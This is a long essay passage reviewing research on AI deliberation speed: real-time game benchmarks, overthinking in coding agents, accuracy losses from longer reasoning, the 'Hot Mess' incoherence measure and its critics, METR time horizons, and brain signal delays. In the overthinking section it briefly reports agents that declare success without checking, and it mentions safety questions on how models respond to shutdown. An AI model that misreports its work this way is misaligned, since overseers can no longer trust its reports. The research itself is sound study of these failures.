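| Parameters | Average bits | Time per decision | Return in one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion | 7.2 | 713 ms | 26.5% |
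| 14 billion | 8 | 801 ms | 23.1% |
| 14 billion | 16 | 1,302 ms | 17.2% |
| 7 billion | 16 | 619 ms | −3.3% |
| 7 billion | 8 | 394 ms | −12.9% |

Speeding up the large model raised its return, up to a point. With 40% of its layers at 4 bits, it answered in 623 milliseconds but earned only 12.9%, and at 60% it earned nothing. The smaller model lost money at every speed. Its 8-bit version was faster than its 16-bit version but lost about four times as much, because trading faster doesn't help a model that chooses bad trades.

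The returns are unrealistic because they come from two shares on a single day, with a simple rule for how delay affects prices. Fast automated trades on real exchanges take under 10 milliseconds, so even the quickest of these agents would have traded far too late.

The second test was the fighting game Street Fighter, where smaller models did best. A model with 3 billion parameters and 30% of its layers at 4 bits took about 195 milliseconds per decision and earned the highest rating. The 1.5-billion-parameter model was faster, at 142 milliseconds, but fought worse. Its extra speed didn't help because the game carries out only about five actions per second.

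The slowest model, GPT-5.5, had the highest win rate in a two-player contest in *OmniGameArena* (2026). The test pauses the game while a model responds, then advances it by the time the response took before applying the model's action. GPT-5.5 took about 16 seconds per decision, while its rivals took four to seven. The rivals were also slow by the standards of a video game, so better decisions could make up for GPT-5.5's extra delay.

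How long an AI can usefully think before answering therefore depends on the task and the competition. In one contest a better decision can be worth a delay of several seconds, while in another a few hundredths of a second matter.

### Slow lessons for a fast player

To address the problem they found, Pan and colleagues use a method they call Two-Timescale Offline Recursive Self-Improvement (TORSI), which divides the work between the two models. GPT-6.1-sol studies between games and writes instructions, and Jev plays without further help.

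In each round, Jev first plays the learning tasks under the live clock. GPT-6.1-sol examines the failures and tries other actions from saved positions, with the game paused or slowed. It then drafts instructions, Jev tries them at full speed, and GPT-6.1-sol revises them. New instructions replace the old ones only if they raise Jev's average score on the separate checking tasks. One Snake lesson is to keep an escape route open instead of chasing food into a dead end. A Mario lesson is to release the jump button before jumping again.

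After two rounds, Jev's live score had risen from 13.51 to 24.19, with gains in all six types of game. Without instructions, Jev had scored 28.3 when the games were paused, so the lessons recovered about 70% of the points it lost when the games ran live. The lessons improved Jev's choices, but it still answered before it could do much analysis. Its live score remained well below GPT-6.1-sol's paused score of 43.9.

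Practice seems to have been essential. When GPT-6.1-sol wrote instructions from records of failed games alone, Jev's score after one round was 13.08, slightly lower than before. When both models also practised, the score was 19.35. The comparison isn't exact, because the versions of the method did not all get the same amount of practice.

The same instructions helped other models. StartLux 4B improved from 12.22 to 25.05, although about four-fifths of that gain came from Temple. StartLux 27B improved from 16.62 to 20.43 but got worse at two of the games.

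This is similar to how a language model learns slowly during training and then answers quickly. But someone has to prepare the fast part in advance. TORSI requires a world that can be reset and tried again, such as a simulator, and a collapsing bridge can't be reset. Pan and colleagues also wrote separate instructions for each type of game and didn't test them on new types, so it is unclear how well a fast player would handle a kind of emergency that its teacher had never studied.

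### Teaching one model when to stop

A single model can also learn to adjust its thinking to the time available. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, to play Snake and Frogger, in which a frog crosses lanes of traffic. They measured time in tokens, which kept hardware speed from affecting the results. The game moved on after every 400, 200, 100 or 50 tokens, whether or not the model had chosen an action. On a service that generates 150 tokens per second, 50 tokens would take a third of a second.

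Schneider and colleagues first trained a version of the model in the usual way, in a world that paused while it thought. When the interval fell from 400 tokens to 50, this version lost at least 97% of its reward. A second version had a fixed limit on its thinking, so it always acted before the game moved on. A third received what they call real-time reasoning training.

The table shows how the three versions did on a Frogger task in which the frog must cross the road and return. None of the versions was trained on this task.

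| Training | Won at 400 tokens | Won at 50 tokens | Wrong move at 50 tokens | Too late at 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paused world | 49.2% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Fixed limit on thinking | 97.2% | 24.2% | 75.8% | 0% |
| Real-time training | 94.6% | 69.3% | 11.7% | 19.0% |

At 50 tokens, the model trained in a paused world lost every game because a car hit the frog while the model was still reasoning, much as the bomb went off while Dennett's robot R1D1 was checking its plan. None of the losses came from a wrong move. This is the clearest case among these experiments of an agent that fails because it doesn't stop thinking. But an excess of data can't have been the cause, because the model was small and the board had only 60 squares. Thinking for longer had never done any harm in training, so the model had no reason to learn to stop.

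The fixed limit produced the opposite failure, with an action every time but often a bad one. Real-time training reduced both kinds of error. It made three changes:

- The model practised in games that kept running.
- It received new observations while it was still reasoning, without having to finish and act first.
- The clock started slowly, at 1,600 tokens per move, and sped up in stages during training.

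When the token budget fell from 400 to 50, the model with all three changes lost 18% of its reward on the kinds of task it had trained on and 31% on new ones. The model with a fixed limit lost 43% and 54% respectively. Schneider and colleagues also trained a version that acted without reasoning, and the real-time model matched or beat it even at 50 tokens.

They then added the three changes one at a time, using Snake tasks of the kinds seen in training. The maximum reward was 1.

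| Training | 200 tokens | 100 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paused world | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Running games | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Plus observations during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Plus a gradually faster clock | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

Practising in games that kept running while the AI thought accounted for most of the recovery at 50 tokens. The gradually faster clock helped less with an unfamiliar Snake task, raising the reward at 50 tokens only from 0.57 to 0.60.

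*LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) describes a way to give some models new text or images while they are reasoning, without extra training. The models could often revise their reasoning after a correction, but some corrections came after the model had already reached its answer.

The trained model learned from experience to approximate an optimal stopping rule. Schneider and colleagues caution that they tested only one small model, in two-dimensional games with simple actions. Their method also needs a world whose speed the trainer can control.

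### Thinking and acting at the same time

An agent that can work on a fast answer and a careful one at the same time doesn't have to choose between them. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, tested this with three games in their Real-Time Reasoning Gym. In Freeway the player crosses a road, in Snake the food disappears after a while, and in Overcooked the player prepares soup with a partner who acts independently. They measured time in tokens, from 32,000 per move down to 4,000, and scored each game from 0 to 1.

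The planning agent used DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, so several moves may pass before it finishes a plan. As the time per move fell from 32,000 tokens to 4,000, its average score dropped from 0.92 to 0.05. The reactive agent used DeepSeek-V3, which answered within the time allowed for each move. Its score didn't fall when it had less time, but it fell from 0.89 on easy games to 0.15 on hard ones.

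AgileThinker, the combined agent, runs the planner and the fast model in parallel. The planner keeps reasoning from one move to the next. Towards the end of each move, the fast model looks at the current game state, reads the planner's unfinished reasoning and chooses an action. AgileThinker's score fell only from 0.90 to 0.58 as it was given less time, and from 0.88 to 0.50 as the games became harder.

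Wen and colleagues give an example from Snake in which the nearest food would lead the snake into a trap. The reactive agent went for the food and crashed three moves later. The planning agent noticed the trap, but was still reasoning about an old position when the snake hit a wall. In AgileThinker, the fast model combined the planner's warning with the current position and steered towards safer food. The warning was based on an old position, but it was still useful because the trap hadn't moved.

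The fast model needed enough time to use the planner's reasoning. When each move lasted 8,000 tokens, it did best with about 5,000 of them in Freeway and 2,000 in the other two games. Most of the benefit remained when the two models shared limited computing capacity. AgileThinker then scored 0.72 in Freeway, 0.58 in Snake and 0.85 in Overcooked, compared with 0.84, 0.54 and 0.92 when the models ran fully in parallel.

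When Schneider and colleagues built AgileThinker with Qwen3-4B, it did much worse, earning an average of only 18% of the possible reward on unfamiliar tasks. Their longest time limit was 400 tokens per move, a tenth of Wen and colleagues' shortest, and their model was far smaller. Running two kinds of thinking in parallel seems to work only if the fast part can make a reasonable choice in the time it has.

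### Programs that act for a slow model

A slow model can also write a program that acts for it. In Freeway, a program written by DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.94 when the model had 32,000 tokens per move, because a simple search finds a safe route across the road. The same approach scored only 0.21 in Snake, where the program could not look far enough ahead.

The leading models of 2026 need this method and use it with more success. *Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) tested them on 100 small games, played from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard. GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning effort passed 75% of the games when they paused while it thought, but only 9% when they ran normally. When it could also write and run code, it passed 31% of the running games. In one game, the player must enter a code on a keyboard whose keys keep moving. Astra wrote a script that found the keys by their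 appearance and clicked them within 200 milliseconds.

*AutoPILOT* (2026) builds an agent around this idea. During the game, the slow model writes small controllers that act on what appears on the screen and interrupt the model when it is needed. A superintelligence could presumably write much better controllers, but a controller can only handle situations its author anticipated.

Thinking harder helped Astra little in games that kept running while it thought. Its highest effort setting raised its pass rate from 8% to 9%, compared with a rise from 58% to 66% on versions of the games that didn't require quick reactions. *LOLPlay* (2026) found that more effort made Astra worse at the battle game League of Legends. Astra completed 25.0% of its tasks at low effort, taking 7.5 seconds per response, but only 16.7% at high effort, taking 16.7 seconds. These experiments can't show whether long reasoning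 also does harm when the world waits.

### Slower than people at games, faster on websites

*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a different test from RealtimeBench. It compared models with people in 20 games and 30 tasks on simulated websites, such as winning a live auction without exceeding a price limit. Five people attempted each task.

People succeeded in 72.0% of their attempts at the games, while the best AI agent managed 31.7%. People acted every 0.87 seconds on average, and the agents every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds. On the websites, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 52.2% of its attempts and people in 7.3%. Tang and colleagues think people needed more time to understand the unfamiliar rules, which the models could read quickly.

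An AI that takes several seconds over each action can therefore be too slow for Snake and still complete a purchase before people do. The human scores come from only 27 participants who were new to the tasks, so practised buyers would probably have done better on the websites.

### How much of the delay would remain

These results depend on how fast companies run their models today. Wen and colleagues also tested AgileThinker measuring time in seconds instead of tokens, and it kept its advantage. DeepSeek's service produced about 21 tokens per second, so they had to allow six minutes per move, or ten hours for a game of 100 moves. On a service ten times faster, the same test would need 36 seconds per move.

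When Aggarwal and Welleck ran the games at 1/64 of normal speed, Astra's pass rate rose from 9% to 57%. Hardware that let the model answer 64 times faster would give it about the same advantage at normal speed, recovering nearly three-quarters of the gap between its pass rates in running and paused games. Closing the rest of the gap would require better judgement about time or even faster answers.

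The delays in these experiments also have little to do with vast data. A description of a Snake board is short, and the model spends most of its time writing one token after another. The tests show that a world can change too fast for an AI, and that an AI can learn to act earlier. They give much less evidence about whether delay must grow with the size of the AI. Only Kang and colleagues compared a range of sizes within one family of models. At 8-bit precision, the model with 1.5 billion parameters took 142 milliseconds per decision and the one with 14 billion took 801. The larger model's owner could still use the smaller one whenever 801 milliseconds was too long.

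Handing over urgent decisions in this way makes them somewhat worse. *SO-Arena* (2026) compared fast decision models with text-writing models on a wide range of choices. The fast models that anyone can download all answered within 0.3 seconds on one chip, but the strongest of them scored about ten points lower overall than GPT-6 Luna. Jev also had a more specific weakness: in a game about crossing a frozen lake, it almost never moved away from the goal to avoid a hole in the ice. A superintelligence that left its urgent decisions to a model like this would act in time, but it would first need to teach the model to move away from a goal when that is necessary to avoid a hazard.

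## Experiments on AI systems that reason for longer

In a live game, long deliberation does harm because the situation changes before the AI answers. In other experiments, the situation stays the same until the AI finishes, so they can show whether long deliberation causes problems even without time pressure. For example, an agent might keep planning and never act, reason its way from a correct answer to a wrong one, or reach a different conclusion each time it considers the same question.

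Most of these experiments use reasoning models, language models trained to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Users can often influence the length of this reasoning with an effort setting, such as "low" or "high", or a token budget.

### Agents that plan instead of acting

Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, looked for excessive deliberation in 19 models working on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real faults in open-source software. An agent has to find and repair each fault by reading files, editing code and running tests, and it sees the result of each action before choosing the next.

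They define overthinking as relying too much on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use feedback from the environment. It took three forms:

- Analysis paralysis: the agent makes ever more elaborate plans and carries out little of them.
- Rogue actions: after an error, the agent issues several actions at once without waiting to see whether the first one worked.
- Premature disengagement: the agent gives up or declares success without checking.

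Only analysis paralysis is a failure to act. An agent that shows either of the other patterns acts or stops too soon.

In a typical case of analysis paralysis, an agent gets an error message about the indentation of line 10, which a person would fix by deleting a few spaces. The agent considers several remedies and talks about rewriting a whole section of the program, but doesn't change line 10. When the same error comes back, the agent starts discussing a different problem.

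Cuadron and colleagues had another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score each recorded attempt for overthinking from 0 to 10, without telling it whether the repair had worked. Four experts also scored 20 of the attempts, and their scores agreed closely with the model's. (The total number of attempts is given as 4,018 in the paper's abstract but 3,908 in its results section.) Under the scoring instructions, an agent that applies the same useless repair three times in a row scores 0, because it waits for feedback each time. The score therefore doesn't detect agents that keep acting without making progress, as the AWS software did when it kept trying to renew its leases.

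Reasoning models had an average score of 3.5, compared with 2.2 for other models. The ratio is about 1.6, although it appears as nearly three in the paper's introduction. Models with higher scores repaired fewer faults. Each extra point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower among reasoning models and about 16 percentage points lower among the others.

### Whether the thinking caused the failures

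These correlations don't show that thinking caused the failures. An agent whose repairs keep failing has more to plan about, so failure can also lead to overthinking. Cuadron and colleagues suspect that small models, which had higher overthinking scores than larger models of the same family, struggle to understand their environment and fall back on their own reasoning. If so, their weakness causes both the overthinking and the failures. The score also counts quitting without checking the result, which makes failure likely however little the agent thought beforehand.

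A better test is to vary how much one model reasons. OpenAI's o1 repaired 21.0% of the faults at low effort and 29.1% at high effort, while its overthinking score fell slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4.

How o1 issued commands seemed to matter more. With function calling, a structured format for using tools, its success rate at high effort rose from 29.1% to 47.7%, and its overthinking score fell from 2.4 to about 1. Cuadron and colleagues doubt that the format explains the whole improvement, because function calling raised o1's result on another test only from 36% to 41%.

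The score also helped the researchers choose between attempts. When o1 made two attempts at low effort and they kept the one with the lower score, it repaired 27.3% of the faults. This cost $800, compared with $1,400 for a single attempt at high effort. Three attempts raised the success rate to 30.3% and cost about $1,200. So even if a system sometimes gets stuck planning, a separate monitor can often detect this and select a better attempt.

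All these models date from early 2025 or earlier. It is unclear how often current models get stuck in planning, but they now finish much longer tasks, which they could not do if they usually planned without acting.

### Easy questions that long reasoning makes harder

Thinking for longer can also lower accuracy. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks to produce this effect. In one, the model is told that it has an apple and an orange, then given some irrelevant statements about probabilities, and finally asked how many fruits it has. The answer is always two. Another version replaces the probabilities with irrelevant computer code.

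The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the controlled experiments, they asked the model for a certain amount of reasoning. In the natural ones, they let the model decide how long to reason, collected five answers to each question and compared the shorter answers with the longer ones.

| Distraction | Model | Experiment | Accuracy with short reasoning | Accuracy with long reasoning |
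|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | Claude Opus 4 | Controlled | Nearly 100% | 85–90% |
| Code | Claude Opus 4 | Controlled | Nearly 100% | About 80% |
| Five statements about probabilities | DeepSeek R1 | Natural | 70% | 30% |

The controlled experiments are better evidence that the extra reasoning caused the harm, because the researchers chose how much reasoning to request. In the natural experiments, a model may write more because it is already confused. DeepSeek R1's large drop appeared only in a natural experiment.

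The reasoning shows that Claude Opus 4 and similar models went wrong by trying to use every piece of information in the question. They sometimes considered the simple answer, then returned to the irrelevant details and gave a wrong one. This resembles Dennett's robot R2D1, which could not stop considering irrelevant facts, although these models did eventually answer.

The models made a different mistake when a question resembled a familiar puzzle. One prompt mentions the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, but the question is only how many rooms there are. The models applied the complicated solution to the birthday paradox, a probability puzzle, instead of answering "one". OpenAI's o3 did better when irrelevant sentences made the puzzle harder to recognise.

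In a more realistic task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study predicted grades best, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave less weight to study and more to sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predicted grades less well. Showing it examples of 8 or 16 other students with their actual grades largely corrected this.

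In their shortest answers to logic puzzles with many clues, models usually worked through the clues in order. In their longest answers, they tried one arrangement after another and kept questioning deductions they had already made. The longer answers were less accurate when models chose the length themselves, but results were mixed when the researchers set it.

These experiments give some support to the worry about vast data, because a system that takes in more data also takes in more irrelevant data. But longer reasoning did not reduce accuracy on standard arithmetic tests, including one whose questions contained irrelevant information, and it made o3 more accurate on the counting task with code in the controlled experiment. Where accuracy did fall, the systems gave wrong answers rather than failing to act.

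The finding also complicates the theory that an ideal reasoner stops thinking when further thought is no longer worth the delay. Further thought can make these models' answers worse, so they sometimes have a reason to stop even when delay does no harm.

### How to measure inconsistent errors

A system could also fail by doing something different each time it faces the same problem. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by separating a model's errors into two parts. Bias is the consistent part, as when a model always picks the same wrong answer. Variance is the part that changes from one run to the next. The two add up to the total error:

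error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

Suppose an agent tries to repair a program ten times from the same starting point, and its repair passes a certain test in eight of those runs. Each pass counts as 1 and each failure as 0, so the agent's average score on that test is 0.8.

1. The error is the average squared distance from a perfect score of 1. Eight runs have a distance of 0 and two have a distance of 1, which gives 0.2.
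2. Bias² is the squared distance between the agent's average and a perfect score, (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04.
3. The variance is the average squared distance of the runs from the agent's own average, which is 0.16.
4. Error-incoherence is 0.16 / 0.2, or 80%.

For a single test like this one, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, as long as the agent fails at least once. So an agent that passes more often gets a higher error-incoherence. The next table uses two tests and four imaginary agents.

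| Agent | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always passes the first test and never the second | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0% |
| Passes each test in half its runs | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Passes each test in 99% of its runs | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99% |
| Never changes the program, so fails both every time | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The third agent is by far the best of the four, yet it has the highest error-incoherence because its rare failures are unpredictable. The fourth is completely paralysed and has an error-incoherence of zero because it fails in exactly the same way every time. High error-incoherence therefore does not indicate paralysis or frequent errors.

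Error-incoherence also differs from a loss of coherent action, which happens between the parts of one system. Error-incoherence is measured across independent runs. An agent could follow a consistent plan within each run and still choose a different plan the next time.

### What happened as reasoning grew longer

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included difficult science questions, general knowledge questions, the software faults from SWE-bench Verified, and safety questions, such as how the model would respond to being switched off. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that works with probabilities.

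Error-incoherence was higher on questions that the models reasoned about for longer and on software repairs that took more actions. On one question about disconnection, Claude Sonnet 4 responded differently in nearly every run.

Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain this result. To test this, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to the same question into a shorter half and a longer half. The longer half still had clearly higher error-incoherence, although its accuracy was about the same. Difficulty therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the comparison doesn't show that long reasoning makes errors less consistent, because a run that happens to start in an unusual direction may take longer and end in an unusual answer.

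They came closer to testing the cause when they changed the reasoning budget on the science questions. Larger budgets made the models more accurate and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. The two results are compatible because a model that spends unusually long on a question may be struggling with it, while a larger budget gives it more chances to notice and correct a mistake.

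Error-incoherence did not consistently rise or fall with model size. In the Qwen3 family, it fell with size on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest ones, though the rise was noisy. Accuracy improved with size at every difficulty level, and improved fastest on the hardest questions.

In a simpler experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks got closer to that point, but their bias fell faster than their variance, so a greater share of their remaining error was inconsistent. Hägele and colleagues also report a survey in which one group of people ranked animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by how incoherent they seemed. The entities that seemed more intelligent also seemed more incoherent. The survey measured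 impressions, though, and people may have taken "incoherent" to mean having complicated goals as well as behaving inconsistently.

When Hägele and colleagues averaged the probabilities from several answers by o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. Averaging 16 answers would cut a variance of 0.16 to 0.01. A superintelligence with many copies could easily use this method, but copies that made the same mistake every time would be harder to correct. Hägele and colleagues caution that an agent usually can't undo its actions in the real world and try again. It could still compare several plans before taking an irreversible step.

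### The dispute over "incoherence"

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. On the forum LessWrong, RobertM (2026) argues in *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case* that their paper emphasises its results selectively, because error-incoherence stayed the same or fell in most of the experiments on model size. In tests of the Gemma 3 family, it fell on four of five groups of questions as the models grew, and rose slightly on the hardest group. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that the overall result depends on how much weight one gives each experiment, and that greater intelligence at least did not consistently reduce incoherence.

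RobertM's stronger objection is to the word "incoherent". A system with a variance of 0.001 and a far smaller bias would count as almost totally incoherent, yet it would hardly ever fail. Sohl-Dickstein answered that such a system would still be less dangerous, because any wrong goal it pursued would not persist between copies or over time. That may be a fair point about safety, but it gives no reason to think the system would be ineffective. Another reader noted that variation can be the best strategy, as in rock-paper-scissors, where a good player deliberately makes different moves in the same situation.

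One author accepted that the term "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The author also agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence, and the team later revised its blog post.

Two other posts criticise the paper's interpretation of its results. *Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* argues that the main experiment, which sorts questions by length of reasoning, does not establish the paper's conclusion. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts that errors become less consistent as reasoning grows longer, but argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. Both objections limit what anyone can predict from the measure. A system that occasionally misreads a clue needs a different remedy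 from one that loses track of its task after a thousand steps, even if both have the same error-incoherence.

### Agents that finish longer tasks

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has found that AI agents are getting better at long tasks. If long deliberation generally led to paralysis or confusion, they should be getting worse. METR records how long skilled people take on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI agents attempt them. It then estimates each model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds four times out of five.

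Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these estimates from METR's data as they stood in October 2026:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 70 minutes |

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that leading models can finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

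An agent can't finish such a task if it often gets stuck. Suppose, for illustration, that a week's work takes an agent 1,000 actions, with the same risk of becoming permanently stuck at each one. The agent can finish half of these tasks only if that risk is below about 0.07% per action. The true risk would have to be lower still, since agents also fail for other reasons. This is good evidence that paralysis is rare in current agents, at least on the kinds of task METR uses.

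METR's time-horizon estimates are much less exact than they look. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 hours to more than 60, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving too few it couldn't do. According to Understanding AI, David Rein of METR publicly stressed how noisy the estimate is. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) explained that correcting one statistical mistake had lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The November update added longer tasks.

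A time horizon describes the amount of human labour in a task, not the time an AI can work by itself, as METR (2026) emphasises. An AI may complete the task much faster or slower than a person would, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model reasoned productively for 12 hours.

The 80% horizons show how unreliable these agents still are. If Claude Opus 4.6 were equally likely to fail in each hour's worth of work, a 50% horizon of 12 hours would imply an 80% horizon of nearly four hours. METR's estimate is only 70 minutes. The uncertainty is large, but the gap suggests that the model fails at some fairly short tasks and finishes some very long ones, and therefore that length is only part of what makes a task hard for an AI.

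### Work that is harder to check

Most of METR's original tasks have results that a computer can check. The November update added some that require judgement, and the models did worse on these. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They did produce designs and scores, so the problem was the quality of the work rather than a failure to act.

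Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses figures from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that agents manage much shorter tasks in ordinary work than METR's chart suggests. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete at 80% success grew much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart had predicted. That is a good reason not to assume that an agent with a one-week horizon can replace an employee for a week. The figures don't show whether the agents failed because they thought for too long, lacked information or made mistakes.

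Another METR experiment shows that a well-funded agent can work for a long time and achieve little. Six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, and each could spend up to $10,000 per attempt. People had already made this training about 33 times faster, and each further 1% had recently cost an estimated $2,500. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, GPT-5.5 made a real improvement of about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were random variation. Agents were often cheaper than people for small improvements but fell behind as budgets grew. At that stage, more thinking and testing costs money without improving the result much, so an agent that judged its own progress well would stop and spend the money on something else.

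### The benefit of reasoning

Reasoning usually helps with hard problems, as it did with o1's software repairs and the science questions, but some tasks need no written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes tests in which Astra had to answer without writing out any reasoning (CoT is short for "chain of thought"). Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 sets of tasks.

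Long reasoning did harm mostly on questions that needed very little thought or contained misleading details. A system that spends the same amount of time on every question will therefore waste effort on easy ones and may get some of them wrong.

### Models that choose how long to think

Reasoning models already adjust their effort to some extent. In experiments by Hägele and colleagues, Qwen3 models of different sizes tended to spend longer reasoning on the same questions as each other, and they got those questions wrong more often. So the models put more effort into problems that were harder for them, without anyone telling them which ones those were.

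Models can still misjudge how hard a problem is. When Gema and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to the counting task, models reasoned for longer although the question was just as easy. They seem to have judged its difficulty partly by how complicated it looked. This could be a serious weakness in a system that receives vast amounts of data, because almost any problem looks complicated when it comes with a million unrelated facts. Selecting the relevant facts first would help, but it raises the frame problem again.

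Training can improve a model's decision about when to stop thinking. Schneider and colleagues did this with a running clock. For tasks without time pressure, a developer could discourage needless thought by subtracting a small amount from the model's reward for each token it writes. Too large a penalty would make the model guess at hard problems, while too small a penalty would give it little reason to stop.

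A fixed limit is cruder but ensures that the reasoning ends. Hägele and colleagues allowed each software repair at most 250 messages and one hour, and Gema and colleagues limited reasoning on the logic puzzles to about 16,000 tokens. These experiments therefore couldn't reveal an agent that would have reasoned forever. They show that an operator can easily prevent endless reasoning, provided the agent, like an anytime algorithm, has a usable answer ready when it reaches the limit.

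## Comparisons with brains, organisations and teams of AI agents

A time limit can stop a single model from reasoning for ever, but a superintelligence would probably have many parts that need to exchange information. Brains, companies and teams of AI agents already work this way. In all three, delay grows with size, but they still act without waiting for every part to have the same information.

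### How delay grows in a brain

Neurons send signals along fibres called axons, the fastest of which carry them at about 100 metres a second. A larger brain needs longer axons, so its signals take longer to arrive. According to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, a signal takes more than 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as to cross a honeybee's.

Thicker axons carry signals faster, but they use more energy and take up more space. Doubling the width of a bare axon doubles its energy use and speeds up the signal by only about 40%. If a brain became twice as wide and its signals still had to cross it in the same time, they would have to travel twice as fast, which would require axons four times as wide. Since those axons would also be twice as long, each would use eight times as much energy and fill 32 times as much space. The increases are smaller for the many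 axons that have an insulating layer called myelin, because their signal speed rises roughly in proportion to their width. Even so, axons in larger brains don't thicken enough to make up for the extra distance.

The corpus callosum is the bundle of axons that joins the two halves of the brain. If, as brains got larger, the corpus callosum thickened enough to keep every connection and every delay unchanged, it would push the halves apart and cancel the benefit. The cables in Sandberg's Zeus have the same problem.

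The physicist Vijay Balasubramanian thinks that adding brain cells very probably brings diminishing returns. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin agrees in Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, an earlier version of the same article. But he doubts that brains face a hard limit comparable to the speed of light. Design seems to matter at least as much as size. A cow's brain is over 100 times as large as a mouse's, but the cow is no smarter. Primates pack their neurons unusually tightly, which keeps the distances between them short, while a rodent with as many neurons as a person would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms.

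Larger animals take longer to respond. More and Donelan (2018), in *Scaling of Sensorimotor Delays in Terrestrial Mammals*, estimated that the total delay in the fastest reflex mammals use when they walk or run is about 17 times longer in the largest mammals than in the smallest. Muscles contribute more of this delay than nerves do. But large animals also move more slowly, so the delay only doubles relative to the time a movement takes.

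A large computer would not have this advantage. An elephant's legs swing slowly because the elephant is big, but an airbag has to open just as quickly whether a small chip or a planet-sized machine controls it.

### Why the halves of a brain do different work

Ringo and colleagues proposed in *Time Is of the Essence* (1994) that the two halves of the human brain specialise because signals take time to travel between them. They estimated that a signal takes over 25 milliseconds to cross through an average fibre. One crossing adds little delay, but a calculation that needed ten round trips would take at least half a second. A large brain can avoid this delay by keeping all the steps of such a calculation in one half.

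They also simulated the idea with small neural networks made of two connected halves. When they cut the connections, the networks that had learned with long delays between the halves lost less of their ability than those that had learned with short delays. The long delays seem to have led each half to rely less on the other.

The conjecture is plausible, but delay can't be the only cause of specialisation, because the two sides of the brain also do different work in fish and chicks, whose brains are tiny. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi gives a related explanation based on the number of connections instead of their speed. A cow has far too many neurons for them to be as well connected to one another as a mouse's. Large brains therefore group neurons with similar functions into modules, with many links inside each module and few between them. Changizi adds that having more modules doesn't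 show that a brain is smarter.

Specialisation seems to reduce the brain's need for long-distance communication without removing it. The neuroscientist Edward Bullmore and his collaborators compared 29 healthy people and found that those with the fastest and most direct communication between brain areas had the best working memory. A correlation in such a small group is weak evidence, but other researchers have found a similar link with IQ.

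Parts of a system may be able to act coherently with little direct communication. Surgeons have cut the corpus callosum, the main connection between the brain's halves, in some people with severe epilepsy. In laboratory tests, one half of such a patient's brain can respond to a picture that the other half hasn't seen. A few patients have found their hands working against each other, especially soon after the operation, but most walk, talk and run their daily lives much as before. The halves still share a body, a history and some deeper connections, and each can see what the body is doing. Two parts of a large machine could similarly keep track of each other by observing the results of each other's actions, provided they work on the same thing in the same place.

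### Ten bits per second

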